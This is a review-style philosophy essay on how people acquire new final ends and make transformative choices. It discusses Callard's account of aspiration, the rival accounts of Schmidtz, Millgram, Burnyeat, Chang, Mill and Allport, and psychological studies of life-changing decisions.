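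Callard could say that the later Jane has authority because she sees something in music that the earlier Jane missed. But then the standard seems to be the value of music, and the later Jane merely knows it better. Callard considers this proposal, which she calls the "value gambit", and replies that we can't understand Jane's pinching as a response to music without mentioning the response it is meant to develop into. That explains how we recognize what Jane is doing, but not why the later Jane is right. If a hypnotist made her adore the ticking of a clock, she might look back on her former indifference with pity, but we would not accept her judgment.

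So Callard has not shown that people should choose by their later ends rather than their present ones. She is more convincing about how to judge the results, since Jane can reasonably call the term a success despite a poor grade, even if she cared most about the grade when she enrolled.

### Two outlooks that cannot be weighed

While she is changing, an aspirant partly holds both her old outlook and the new one. Callard thinks the resulting conflict differs from an ordinary conflict of desires, such as when a woman wants to see a film and hear a concert on the same evening. She chooses the concert, finds that it has sold out, and goes to the film as her second choice.

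*Aspiration summary* (2023), a reader's guide to Callard's book, retells a contrasting case that Callard adapts from Frankfurt. A wife is about to post a letter for her husband as a favour. She loves him, but she is also bitter about his many small cruelties, and it occurs to her to throw the letter into a nearby bin. She acts on her love and reaches for the mailbox. When she finds it locked, she does not turn to the bin as her second choice.

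Callard calls this an intrinsic conflict. The wife's love and her spite each belong to a larger way of seeing her marriage, in which the other feeling seems out of place. When she sees her husband lovingly, she sees no benefit in hurting him that she could weigh against a larger one. By contrast, someone who must choose between two beloved children sees the value of both at once and can't decide which matters more.

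Callard tells Marshall that she came to this idea by thinking about people who break their diets. Suppose a dieter gives the taste of a cookie a value of 3 and her health a value of 5, concludes that she shouldn't eat the cookie, and eats it anyway. Callard thinks the taste can't be her reason, because she has already counted it, so her reason must come from an outlook that her calculation left out. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the strength of a craving need not match the value a person gives to satisfying it.

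Frankfurt thought a person could resolve such a conflict by deciding which desire to identify with. Callard objects that the wife may know which side she is on and still feel bitter next week. She has to redirect her attention over a long time, for instance by dwelling on happy memories and avoiding reminders of the bad ones.

Payne (2026), in *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?*, identifies a further disagreement. Frankfurt holds that to love oneself is to love wholeheartedly whatever one loves. Aspirants are divided, so on this view they seem to lack self-love, even though trying to become a better person looks like a good example of it. Payne suggests treating wholeheartedness as an ideal, so that aspirants show self-love by moving toward it. Frankfurt himself allows that a person who loves nothing can show self-love by taking steps toward loving something.

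Not every aspirant is divided like the wife. Payne's example is a child who wants both to be a concert pianist and to play with her friends. If she sat down to practise and found the piano locked, she would probably run outside happily, so by the test of the letter her conflict is an ordinary one about how to spend an afternoon. Callard's description fits better when someone takes pride in not valuing a thing, like a man who thinks his indifference to art shows how unpretentious he is.

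The wife also has to choose which side of her conflict to favour. She could work at loving her husband or at no longer loving a man who treats her badly, and she might later be glad of either. Callard admits, as Wolfson points out, that she has not explained how people come to favour one side of such a conflict. Wolfson thinks this is a serious gap in a theory meant to explain how aspiring resolves it. A friend advising the wife would ask how cruel the husband is and whether he is likely to change.

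### Aspirants who fail or give up

Callard's opening example is Alcibiades, who feels ashamed of his pursuit of honour when he is with Socrates but resumes it whenever they part. He never becomes a lover of wisdom, so he has no later self to set a standard for his efforts. Callard calls him an irrational aspirant, but Wolfson suspects he is just a confused young man with incompatible goals, who is pursuing Socrates more than philosophy.

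Callard's wording suggests a way to deal with aspirations that fail. She writes that aspirants hope the person they aspire to be "would (and will!) approve of them". Only the "will" requires that person to exist someday. If Jane died halfway through the class, we could still say that she had been listening well, because a person who loved music would think so.

Giving up is a more awkward case, because the person does have a later self. Suppose Jane quits after a month and decides that concerts are for snobs. Her later self thinks she wasted her time. Callard can reply that Jane was not trying to become this person, so this person's opinion doesn't set the standard. That seems right, but then the standard comes from what Jane was aiming at, not from whoever she turns out to be. Since she had only a vague idea of her aim, we have to fill it in from what we know about music.

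It can also be hard to tell whether someone is still trying to change. *Backsliding and Bad Faith* asks how people who slip while trying to change differ from people in denial, since both may say "That's not who I really am". A father who has shouted at his children might say this in either case. If he has also begun leaving the room when he feels himself getting angry, that is some evidence that he is trying, whether or not he succeeds.

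### How much of the change is her own work

Aspirants depend heavily on other people. Callard contrasts them with patients, who know they want a cure and can leave the medicine to a doctor. Jane wants to appreciate music herself, so her teacher can't do it for her. She relies on him to care about music while she is learning to, and relies on him less as she improves.

Callard therefore treats responsibility for one's values as a matter of degree. Suppose two children learn to appreciate the same piece of music. One has talent, a musical family and plenty of free time, and the other has none of these. Callard tells Marshall that the child with the advantages is probably less responsible for what he now values, because people are responsible for their good values to the extent that they acquired them by aspiring. Taken strictly, this implies that people deserve no credit for self-cultivation.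 A short-tempered woman who has always valued patience and slowly makes herself patient has not aspired in Callard's sense, yet she surely deserves credit for the result.

Surroundings also supply the starting point. Callard imagines someone who happens to find himself in Osaka, where the food sparks an interest that he develops into a passion. He did not create that first interest, so if being the author of a value means creating everything that went into it, he is not the author of his passion either. Callard would do better to reject that requirement, since a carpenter has made a table even if she did not make the wood. But a self-cultivator can say the same about the values she started with, so Callard's regress becomes a much weaker objection to her authorship.

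Callard thinks nobody acquires bad values by aspiring, so she gives a different account of them. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, she argues that people are to blame for their bad values when they have culpably failed to aspire to better ones, though an abusive or impoverished upbringing reduces the blame.

One ruthless businessman picked up his attitudes from colleagues without much thought. Another believed that pity was a weakness and spent years training himself not to feel it. On Callard's account, both are to blame for failing to aspire to something better. She could add that the second man is more to blame because his efforts show that he was able to change. But that answer still treats his ruthlessness as something he neglected to prevent, when he worked to achieve it.

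## Other philosophical accounts of how ends are acquired

In Callard's dilemma, a person's new values come either from her old ones or from luck and other people's influence. Other writers, most of them decades before Callard, have described processes that do not fit this division neatly. An instrumentalist, as Fehige defines the position in *Instrumentalism* (2001), would deny that any of these processes could make an end rational, because the doctrine holds that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot.

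### Making a vague end specific

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai titled an essay *Deliberation Is of Ends* in reply to Aristotle. He thought that finding the means to a settled end is largely a technical problem, and that we deliberate in the full sense when our ends conflict. Suppose a teacher's father falls ill in another city. She knows how to ask for leave and buy a train ticket, but she has to think about how much her pupils and her father each matter. By the end she may care less about her work than she did. But she had both ends at the start, so weighing them does not explain how anyone acquires a new one.

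According to David Wiggins's *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, people often start with a very vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an amusing evening, and look for something that would count as having it. A retired man who wants to do something useful might consider driving for a food bank, sitting on the parish council or teaching adults to read. Teaching would be his way of being useful, rather than a cause of it in the way that a pill causes sleep, and he might come to care about teaching for its own sake.

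He still needs a non-arbitrary way to choose among the three. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson proposes that a person should specify a vague end in the way that best fits all her other ends. Her trained perception of the situation helps her notice which of those ends are at stake. If the retired man hates committees, enjoys company and keeps Wednesdays free for his granddaughter, the reading lessons probably fit best. Richardson also applies this method to a person's ultimate end, and thinks Aristotle works out what happiness is in much the same way.

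In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) objects that deliberating about how to fill in an end is different from deliberating about whether to have it. A man can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit. The retired man has compared three ways of being useful but never asked whether to be useful. On a view like Richardson's, he could ask that too, by seeing how well usefulness fits with everything else he cares about. But judging ends by fit favours those that resemble the ones a person already has. Few of the existing ends of Jane, the music student, would fit better with a love of Schubert than with a love of programming.

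### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz has a different explanation of how people choose final ends. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants to settle on a career but has no idea what she wants to do. She chooses surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her initial goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves such an end by coming to have other ends.

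Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. So even if Kate chose medicine in order to have a career, medicine need not be only an instrumental end for her. Schmidtz may have developed his own love of writing partly because academics who love to write tend to do well, but it does not follow that he will lose interest in writing when he retires.

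If Kate had wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to operate. Her teenage wish to find a career also goes away, but because she has found one, and her reasons for being a surgeon remain. She can still value having a career. Schmidtz compares this to a car, which its owner always values but has to pursue only if the parking brake fails and it rolls down the hill.

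Any career would satisfy the wish for a career, so Kate needs another way to compare medicine with playing jazz guitar. Schmidtz suggests that people have a broader end of finding things to live for, which they can achieve to varying degrees. Kate's friends find her guitar playing intolerable, so she will never feel competent at it. Surgery suits her talents and is difficult enough to hold her interest. If no option had stood out, she might have done best to pick one and hope to grow into it.

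This broader end creates a problem. Kate may still want more to live for long after she has qualified, so a critic could say that surgery is her means to that. Schmidtz answers that a person could in principle have enough to live for, but many people never do. His distinction between choosing an end and pursuing it gives a better answer, because it works even if the old end persists. A man who married because he was lonely may still dislike being alone and yet love his wife for her own sake.

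Schmidtz also replies to the regress that led Callard back to an infant with no values of its own. Suppose a person begins with only an instinct to survive. Finding things to live for strengthens her will to live, so she has a reason to look for some. Once she has found them, she needs to stay alive to pursue them, so she no longer seeks survival merely by instinct. Each end is now justified in terms of another. Schmidtz compares the instinct to a launching pad rather than a foundation, because her ends do not continue to rest on it.

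A circle like this shows that a person's ends support one another, but a gangster's ends might do so too. Schmidtz can still criticize the ends of some contented people. If a chess grandmaster is perfectly satisfied because chess has destroyed his capacity to care about anything else, he has less to live for than he could have had. A gangster with a busy and absorbing life would escape this criticism. Schmidtz says he is trying to show only that people can choose final ends rationally, not that the ends themselves are rational.

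### Learning from experience what matters

Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, describes an acquaintance, Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after office plants. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves, and she tried to save it because replacing it would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. Michelle was thrilled. She learned that she liked bringing living things back to health, and decided that her next job would involve more of it.

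Millgram compares Michelle's pleasure to seeing. Someone who opens the refrigerator and sees a carton of milk believes that there is milk without inferring it, though the belief may be wrong. Similarly, he thinks, to take pleasure in something is to judge from experience that it is desirable, and this judgement can also be wrong. By "pleasure" he means the feeling of being engaged by a task and wanting to go on with it, which need not involve any particular sensation. Michelle then generalizes from one tree to living things, much as people generalize from what they observe.

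An instrumentalist will say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and has found a new way to get it. Millgram thinks this mistakes pleasure, which is a sign, for a goal. People who investigate a question usually end up with more convictions than they had before, but they investigate because they want the truth. Someone who wanted only convictions could get them by listening to persuasive salesmen. Likewise, pleasure guided Michelle toward caring for trees, but if pleasure had been all she wanted, she would not really have cared about the trees. Millgram later developed the argument in a book, *Practical Induction*. According to *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* (Shemmer, 2020), Millgram's book attacks the claim that desires give us reasons independently of any other fact.

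Michelle's evidence may be poor, however. If I doubt that there is milk in the carton, I can shake it or ask someone else to look. It is harder to check whether something that feels worth doing really is. Millgram accepts that pleasure misleads drug addicts.

Displeasure can mislead people too. Millgram also describes Pat, a dancer who supported herself by waiting tables. She began each new job with enthusiasm, soon hated it and got herself fired. She eventually took her misery as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing and gave up waitressing for good. Pat was probably right, but Jane also has to force herself through her first symphonies, and she would drop the class if she reasoned as Pat did. Millgram can say that a beginner's displeasure is weak evidence, but a beginner can seldom tell whether she is bored because she is new to music or because music is not for her.

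### Learning by practice

On Aristotle's account, the learner has someone to tell him when to persist. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, asks how, on this account, doing good things could teach anyone that those things are good. Suppose a boy's parents tell him that sharing his belongings is just. He may believe them, but at first he has only their word for it. They have him share repeatedly until he enjoys sharing because it is just. He can then say he has learned that sharing is just, and mean more by it than a child who has only been told so. He still does not know why it is just, and Aristotle's lectures on ethics are for people who have reached this stage and want the explanation.

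In a passage that Wolfson quotes, Burnyeat says that learning to enjoy something is "not sharply distinct from learning that the thing in question is enjoyable". A person learns, in the full sense, that skiing is enjoyable by trying it and coming to enjoy it. Burnyeat's learner resembles an aspirant because he works at something before he can appreciate it, but he doesn't need a special kind of reason, since he can rely on people he trusts until he can judge for himself. Wolfson finds it baffling that Callard's book about learning to value things doesn't discuss Burnyeat's essay.

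Skiing is an easier example than courage because most people who get good at skiing like it. Aristotle admits that brave acts bring wounds and death, and that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant, except in so far as it achieves its aim. A soldier who holds his position and loses the battle may have enjoyed none of it. He may have learned that standing firm is noble by feeling ashamed the last time he ran.

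Practice could also teach a gangster's son to enjoy keeping quiet when the police question him. Burnyeat can describe the boy who shares as "learning" because the boy's parents were right about sharing. Aristotle accepts that a great deal depends on a good upbringing, but a child can't check whether he is getting one.

### Committing oneself when reasons run out

Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that are themselves transforming. Mike May had been blind for 43 years when an operation partly restored his sight, and being able to see changed him. By contrast, a Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to give up her wealth and volunteer in a war zone may change who she is simply by deciding, so that she makes the change herself instead of undergoing it.

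Chang's explanation of the second kind begins with a woman whose reasons for and against having a child are "on a par". Neither life would be better for her, but the two are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a part-time nanny, would make it the better option, but a nanny may not make that difference. The woman can commit herself to forming a bond with a child. Chang thinks this commitment creates a new reason, and that the woman may then have most reason to become a parent.

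On this view, the reasons a person creates through her commitments make her the sort of person she is, so she changes herself by creating a new one. She could instead "plump" for a child, which means choosing arbitrarily, or drift into parenthood because all her friends are having children. In either case she would not have transformed herself, though parenthood might still transform her.

Chang argues that our commitments can settle what we should do only when our other reasons don't. This is a reply to the philosopher Jerry Cohen, who objected to Korsgaard that if people can create reasons by willing, they can seemingly give themselves a reason to do anything. Cohen's example was a mafioso who decides to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps. In Chang's view, the mafioso has excellent reasons not to shoot anybody, and no commitment of his can outweigh them.

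This rule limits the reasons the mafioso can create by committing himself, but it also creates a problem for the woman. Her other reasons did not favour having a child, so she had no more reason to commit herself to that than to a life without children. Chang would say that committing differs from plumping because the woman puts herself behind her choice. This is a real difference in attitude, but it is not obvious why the attitude should give her a reason.

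A person can also have a new reason before she has a new final end. The woman can commit to a bond with a child who does not yet exist, but she will not love that child until later. Jane could commit to music this evening and be bored by it tomorrow, though her commitment might still keep her in the class long enough for practice to have its effect.

### Means that become ends

John Stuart Mill thought that people can acquire ends without reasoning about them. In *Utilitarianism* he observes that we first want money for the things it buys. Because we so often associate it with the pleasure those things bring, we may come to want it for its own sake, and some people would rather have it than spend it. Mill thought people could come to love virtue in the same way.

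Mill added that a person who loves money or virtue for its own sake wants it as a part of happiness, so happiness remains the only ultimate end and only its ingredients change. Like the suggestion that a parent wanted a fulfilling life all along, this account is hard to test, because it fits even a miser who has stopped wanting anything that money can buy.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argues in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree does not depend on the seed it came from. He does not posit a permanent end underlying both. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea when he is a wealthy banker. A student may take a subject because it is compulsory or taught at a convenient hour, and end up absorbed in it for life. Brad, who takes the music class only for the grade,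 could come to love music in the same way.

One of Allport's examples is a mother who does not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and the neighbours' opinion, or hopes for support in old age. She comes to love him through looking after him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours blame her for indulging him. All her original motives would now lead her to give him up, but she stands by him.

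Allport's principle covers too much. His evidence includes rats whose ears experimenters had irritated. A month later, when no trace of the irritation remained, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often. He also cites phobias, stammering, an alcoholic's cravings and Louis Pasteur's devotion to research. In all these cases something outlasts its original cause. But a man with a phobia of lifts usually wishes he could get rid of it, whereas the mother does not wish to stop loving her son. The principle by itself also does not predict which means will become ends, and some, such as the bus a person takes to work for thirty years, rarely do.

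### Reasons and new ends

These accounts differ on whether the person acts for a reason throughout and whether her new end follows from one she already had.

| How the person gets the new end | Does she act for a reason throughout? | Did an old end imply the new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a vague end specific | Yes | Partly, since other ends would also have satisfied the old one |
| Choosing an end in order to have one | Yes, though it may not favour this end over others | No |
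| Learning from experience | Yes, though at first she is not looking for a new end | No |
| Practice under guidance | Yes, though at first she takes its value on trust | No |
| Commitment | Not when she chooses which commitment to make | No |
| Association | For each thing she does, but not for the change in what she cares about | No, unless happiness counts as the old end |

Michelle's story does not fit either side of Callard's dilemma well. Nothing she cared about implied that she should care about reviving trees, and she came across the dying one by chance. But she took her enjoyment of the work as evidence and drew a conclusion from it, so the change did not merely happen to her. Kate played an even more active part, since she was looking for an end, though not for surgery in particular.

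Neither is quite like Jane, who is trying to value one particular thing before she can appreciate it. The learner under guidance is the most like her, but Jane's story could draw on several of these accounts. She might enrol because she wants something to care about, trust her teacher through the dull weeks, and take her eventual enjoyment as a sign that he was right. She would then have an ordinary reason at every stage, as Wolfson and Katsafanas would expect.

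Hume could accept much of this, because in most of these accounts something besides reason completes the change. Kate reasons her way into medical school, but years of medicine presumably make her love it. Chang's woman relies on an act of will, and the reluctant mother on habit. The cases of Michelle and the boy who shares are harder for him to accept, because Millgram and Burnyeat both treat enjoyment as a way to learn what is worth caring about. If they are right, learning from experience can give a person a new final end. But if enjoyment is just another passion, Michelle has learned only about herself, not about the value of trees.

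## Surveys and experiments on how people predict and make life-changing choices

People usually have to decide whether to marry, emigrate or have a child before they can learn whether they will like it. Psychologists have begun to study how people make these decisions. Transformative experiences are hard to produce in a laboratory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, so most researchers ask people to recall a real decision or imagine one.

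### The decisions people report and how they make them

In an online survey, 62 adults described some of the biggest decisions of their lives, and their answers fell into 58 types. Another 120 people rated each type for importance and guessed how many adults would list it among their ten biggest decisions. Getting married, having a child and buying a home scored high on both.

The psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger and her colleagues proposed in 2024 that life-changing decisions have five features: conflicting considerations, a change of self, uncertainty about what the experience will be like, irreversibility and risk. They took their examples from books, blogs and news stories. In *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, an Unraveling Behavior podcast interview, Hechtlinger says that deciding to remain childless is also a life-changing decision, because the person has considered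 a change even if it never happens.

She also describes some simple strategies. Someone choosing a country to move to can rule out those too far from their family, then those with poor job prospects, and so on until one is left. Before he founded Amazon, Jeff Bezos imagined himself in old age and asked whether he would regret starting the company or regret not starting it. He thought he would regret only not starting it, so he went ahead.

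This rule doesn't use utilities, but it still has the problem of the two later selves. The old man who started the company answers the first question, and the old man who never did answers the second. If both would be content, as Baumann's Simone would be with or without a child, the rule doesn't favor either choice.

Hechtlinger and her colleagues then asked about a thousand people in the UK about important decisions they had made in the previous two years. Most had used simple strategies that involve no trade-offs, but when asked how someone else should make the same decision, most recommended weighing the options against one another. *How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) reports five studies covering the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. People in all five countries relied mainly on simple strategies, and those who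 did were as satisfied with the results as those who used more complex ones. Most people recommended complex strategies to others only in the Western countries.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics in the Real World* suggests that the pressure to be "rational" about life-changing decisions may therefore be cultural. The finding about satisfaction supports simple strategies less strongly than it seems to, because people chose their own strategies and may have deliberated longest over the hardest decisions. Hechtlinger adds that people in both groups felt little regret, and she suspects that they find ways to justify a choice they cannot undo.

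### Do people weigh what it will be like?

In 2018 Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would decide whether to have a child. The 53 respondents who were not already parents rated six considerations from 0 to 10. In *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (2021), Chituc, Paul and Crockett repeated the survey with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. The considerations ranked in the same order by average rating in both surveys.

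| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with other goals in life | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to become a different person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

Reuter and Messerli concluded that what parenthood will feel like is not central to the decision whether to have a child. They divided each person's rating for this factor by the sum of her six ratings, which gave it an average weight of 17 per cent. In their model, a person can choose rationally as long as the unknown feeling could not change which option the other factors favour.

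Suppose a woman gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.40, money 0.35 and the feeling of parenthood 0.25. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither option, so its weight is split equally. Having a child then scores 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575 and remaining childless scores 0.175. If parenthood would feel dreadful, the childless option gains 0.25 at most, for a total of 0.425, so she should still have the child. Reuter and Messerli applied each respondent's weights to all 32 ways in which the five other considerations could count for or against having a child. On average, those considerations determined the choice in about 65 per cent of the combinations, regardless of how parenthood would feel.

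The figure of 17 per cent is limited evidence of how much people care about the feeling of parenthood. Six equally important considerations would get 16.7 per cent each. For the feeling to reach 50 per cent, someone who rated it 10 would have to give the other five a total of at most 10, an average of at most 2 each. Few people would rate their partner and their finances that low, however much they cared about the feeling.

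The model also limits how good or bad the experience can be, whereas Paul thinks it might outweigh everything else. *Rational transformative decision-making* offers a way for someone who wants the transformative outcome to control this risk, using what she knows from her past decisions.

Chituc and colleagues, who include Paul, explain the ratings differently. People often give little weight to a consideration because they find it hard to judge, even if they care about it. A novice buying a diamond may go by size because he cannot tell a clear stone from a cloudy one. If the same is true of parenthood, people should want to know more about what it is like. So the researchers asked their 100 participants to imagine spending 24 hours in a possible future as the parent of their own child, then returning with vivid memories of the day.

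Seventy-six per cent would go, and most of them said they wanted to see what being a parent was like. Interest was highest, at 96 per cent, among those who wanted children but were unsure, and lowest, at 47 per cent, among those certain they did not. Of those who would go, 91 per cent would pay. The median offer was $150, though a few people offered far more, up to $10 million. Zoh, Paul and Crockett (2024) develop the argument with further experiments in *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*.

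These answers show that people care what parenthood is like, but they don't show that people need to know this before choosing. Most house buyers would pay to spend a night in a house before buying it, but they can have good reasons to buy it without doing so. The median price of $150 is also low for a preview of something that lasts decades, although prices in an imaginary market may not mean much.

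### Yellow grapes and electric shocks

Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) built a computer model of someone deciding whether to try an unfamiliar food. The model groups foods into categories, such as grapes within fruit, and treats shape as a better guide to taste than colour. It therefore predicts that a yellow grape will taste like a green grape, even though the green grape is closer in colour to broccoli. It can also create a new category for a food that fits no existing one, and add a bonus or penalty for novelty. If someone expects durian to taste slightly unpleasant, at −2, but values discovering a new kind of food at 3, the total is 1, so she should try it.

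The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this work as evidence that people use familiar experiences to judge unfamiliar ones, but the grape model shows only how they could do so. The model also works best when people have had a similar experience, and the closest a childless person has come to parenthood may be a weekend with a niece.

Zimmerman and Ullman also ran experiments on changes in preference. They asked online participants to imagine two doors, one leading to five minutes with a puppy and the other to five minutes of mildly painful electric shocks. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated the puppy at about 70 and the shocks at about −65. The first experiment asked them to imagine a button that would make the puppy even more enjoyable for those five minutes, and 71 per cent of 79 people said they would press it. Some who refused said the puppy was pleasant enough already,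 and one compared the button to a drug.

In the second experiment, the button would make the shocks more pleasant than the puppy. Only 31 of 64 people would press it, although pressing it would let them enjoy themselves more. Zimmerman and Ullman explain this by supposing that people mix their present and later preferences:

value of the changed future = (1 − α) × later utility + α × present utility

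If α is 0, a person considers only how much she will enjoy the shocks once she likes them. If α is 1, she judges them entirely by her present dislike, as the fixed-goal model requires. Suppose the button would raise the value she places on the shocks from −65 to 90. A person with an α of 0.13 values the changed future at 0.87 × 90 − 0.13 × 65, or about 70, which is the same as the puppy's present value to her. Since about half of the participants would press the button, an α of roughly 0.1 fits the result, but so does a population in which half the people consider only their later preferences and the other half only their present ones.

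A third button would make people certain that the puppy was behind the left door, whether or not it was. Only 24 of 64 would press it. This makes sense because a person who becomes certain without evidence may open the wrong door, whereas a new liking can bring real enjoyment.

These changes were imaginary and lasted five minutes. McCoy and Ullman (2019) report in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* that most people they and Paul asked to imagine outlandish, life-altering choices found it highly enjoyable. People often find real choices of this kind agonizing, so their answers to imaginary ones may be a poor guide to what they would do.

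### Trusting one's gut

Paul ties authentic choice to imagining the outcome. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, tested whether ordinary people connect authenticity with a particular way of deciding. In the first of five experiments, 654 American adults each read about one of twelve kinds of decision, in which gut feeling favoured one option and careful analysis the other. In the romance story, the reader feels an immediate connection with Alex and none with Taylor. The reader then spends an afternoon with a relationship counsellor, listing what matters in a partner, and Alex scores 35 per cent to Taylor's 65.

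People thought gut feeling should count for more in some areas, such as romance, than in others, such as investment. The person in the story had already done the analysis, so saving effort could not explain a preference for gut feeling. Across all the stories, people said they relied on intuition more than they should, rating their actual reliance at 4.69 out of 7 and the proper level at 4.25.

In later experiments, Oktar and Lombrozo found that people generally saw intuitive decisions as more authentic. They then varied how important authenticity was to a decision, first with 177 participants and then with 526. When authenticity mattered more, people gave intuition a larger role and thought less of advice from an expert or an artificial intelligence, but they did not give reasoning a smaller role.

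This partly supports Paul. Her Sally and Anne, who decide about motherhood entirely by surveys, would probably strike many of these participants as inauthentic. But Oktar and Lombrozo count simulating possible futures as a kind of deliberation, and their participants associated authenticity with gut feeling. A woman who has always felt that she wants children and never pictures life with them might seem more authentic to these participants than one who follows Paul's procedure. But none of the twelve decisions in the first experiment was about parenthood, and the association between authenticity and intuition may not be universal. In some research, people from Eastern cultures thought that deliberate choices reflected the true self better.

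The preference for deciding alone seems to be more widespread. Pittwire's *Most people turn inward to make tough decisions* (2025), from the University of Pittsburgh, describes a study in 12 countries in which people preferred their own reflection to advice. Advice may be more useful than they think. In UTS's *Making a big life-changing decision* (2026), a researcher reports that people judged their decisions more positively years later if they had taken more advice. But the advice may not be the cause, since people with many advisers may also have more friends to help them when a decision goes badly.

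### What people think survives a change

Ullmann-Margalit thought that someone whose core has changed is no longer the person who made the decision. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked people which mental changes would make someone a different person, and found that changes in moral traits mattered more than changes in memory, perception or taste. In 2015 they surveyed 248 relatives of patients with neurodegenerative diseases. Moral change, such as a loss of honesty or compassion, best predicted whether a patient seemed like a stranger, and memory loss made little difference.

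Molouki and Bartels (2017) found that people felt more continuity with a future self who had improved than with one who had got worse. McCoy and Ullman describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked participants which of their features caused others, and how much changing each feature would disrupt the self. Participants expected losing a feature to be more disruptive the more they thought it influenced the rest. Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels have since applied this research to transformative experience.

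These results may help explain why readers side with Parfit's young Russian, who would lose his moral ideals, yet accept the man who became a happy, boring father. But people judge improvement by their current values. When a woman says she would still be herself if she became more devoted to her family, she may only mean that she already approves of devotion. She can't use that answer to decide what to do about a change that only her later self would welcome.

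### Predicting one's own change

People make systematic mistakes when they predict how they will feel. McCoy and Ullman point out that becoming a parent also changes a person's environment, bringing different company and less sleep, and that people tend to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances. A woman who thinks of herself as patient may predict that she will be a patient mother without considering how months of broken sleep will affect her.

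Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied how much people expect their personalities, values and preferences to change. They asked some of their more than 19,000 participants, aged 18 to 68, how much they had changed in the past ten years, and asked others to predict how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concerned the same decade of life. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion".

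The researchers also found that people underestimated how much their tastes would change when deciding what to pay for a concert. Participants offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but other participants offered only $80 for a concert that week by the band they had loved ten years earlier.

The gap between the change people remember and the change they predict could arise because they underestimate future change or because they exaggerate past change. Quoidbach and colleagues compared their figures with a long-running American study and found that people had predicted too little change, but the comparison covered only personality, not values. In a study of personality and life satisfaction, Haas and Omura (2022) found a larger gap among Americans than among Japanese people.

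The questionnaire can also miss changes that people expect. In parts of the study, people answered the questions as they thought they would answer them in ten years. Suppose a woman rates the importance of religion at 5 out of 10 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it 2 or 8 in ten years. Her best single guess is the average, 5. The researchers would record that she predicts no change, even though she is sure her rating will move by three points.

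Some preferences may be too unsettled to predict at all. In an experiment that McCoy and Ullman recount, students who were first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend a professor's poetry reading found it more attractive than students who were first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. If a question can create a preference like this, a different answer ten years later need not show that the person has changed. This worry is less serious for a parent's love of her child, which hardly depends on how a researcher words the question.

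### Levitt's coin toss

In all these studies, people either imagined a change or had chosen it themselves. The economist Steven Levitt pushed some people toward a real change at random. He set up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin, and they tossed it more than 20,000 times. One side meant they should make the change they were considering, and the other meant they should not. Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

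Many people ignored the coin toss, but on important questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, those whose toss came up for change were more likely to make the change. Six months later, they were also happier than those whose toss came up for staying as they were.

Suppose that 55 per cent of the people assigned to change by the coin toss did so, compared with 30 per cent of the others, and that the group assigned to change was on average half a point happier on a ten-point scale. If the toss affected happiness only by changing what people did, the extra 25 per cent who changed account for the whole difference, and they gained an average of 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 points each. This estimate applies only to people whose choice depended on the toss, and not to someone who would have stayed in her job whatever the result.

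Avantis Investors' *Psychology of Big Life Decisions* suggests that people considering a big change may be happier if they make it, though its author hesitates to recommend flipping a coin. Even if this is true on average, an average is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular person, as *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* observes about the life satisfaction of new parents. The last survey, at six months, was also too early to measure the effects of some changes. A couple whose coin toss came up in favor of having a child would normally still have been waiting for the birth.

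Levitt measured happiness and satisfaction, so his results do not show whether anyone acquired a new final end. One woman who leaves a dull job may be happier because she has more time for the friends she always cared about, and another because she has come to value her new work for its own sake. Both could give the same answers to Levitt's survey. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what each cared about before and after the move, and whether she would give up the new work for something that served her older ends equally well.

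### What surveys can test in Paul's argument

Paul's argument starts from the claim that people ordinarily decide whether to have a child by imagining life with and without one. Hechtlinger's survey results suggest that many people use simpler methods, though one of these, asking what they will regret, still involves imagining the future. Survey answers from Chituc and colleagues suggest that people do care what an experience will be like, but surveys can't establish whether they should care so much, which is a question for argument.

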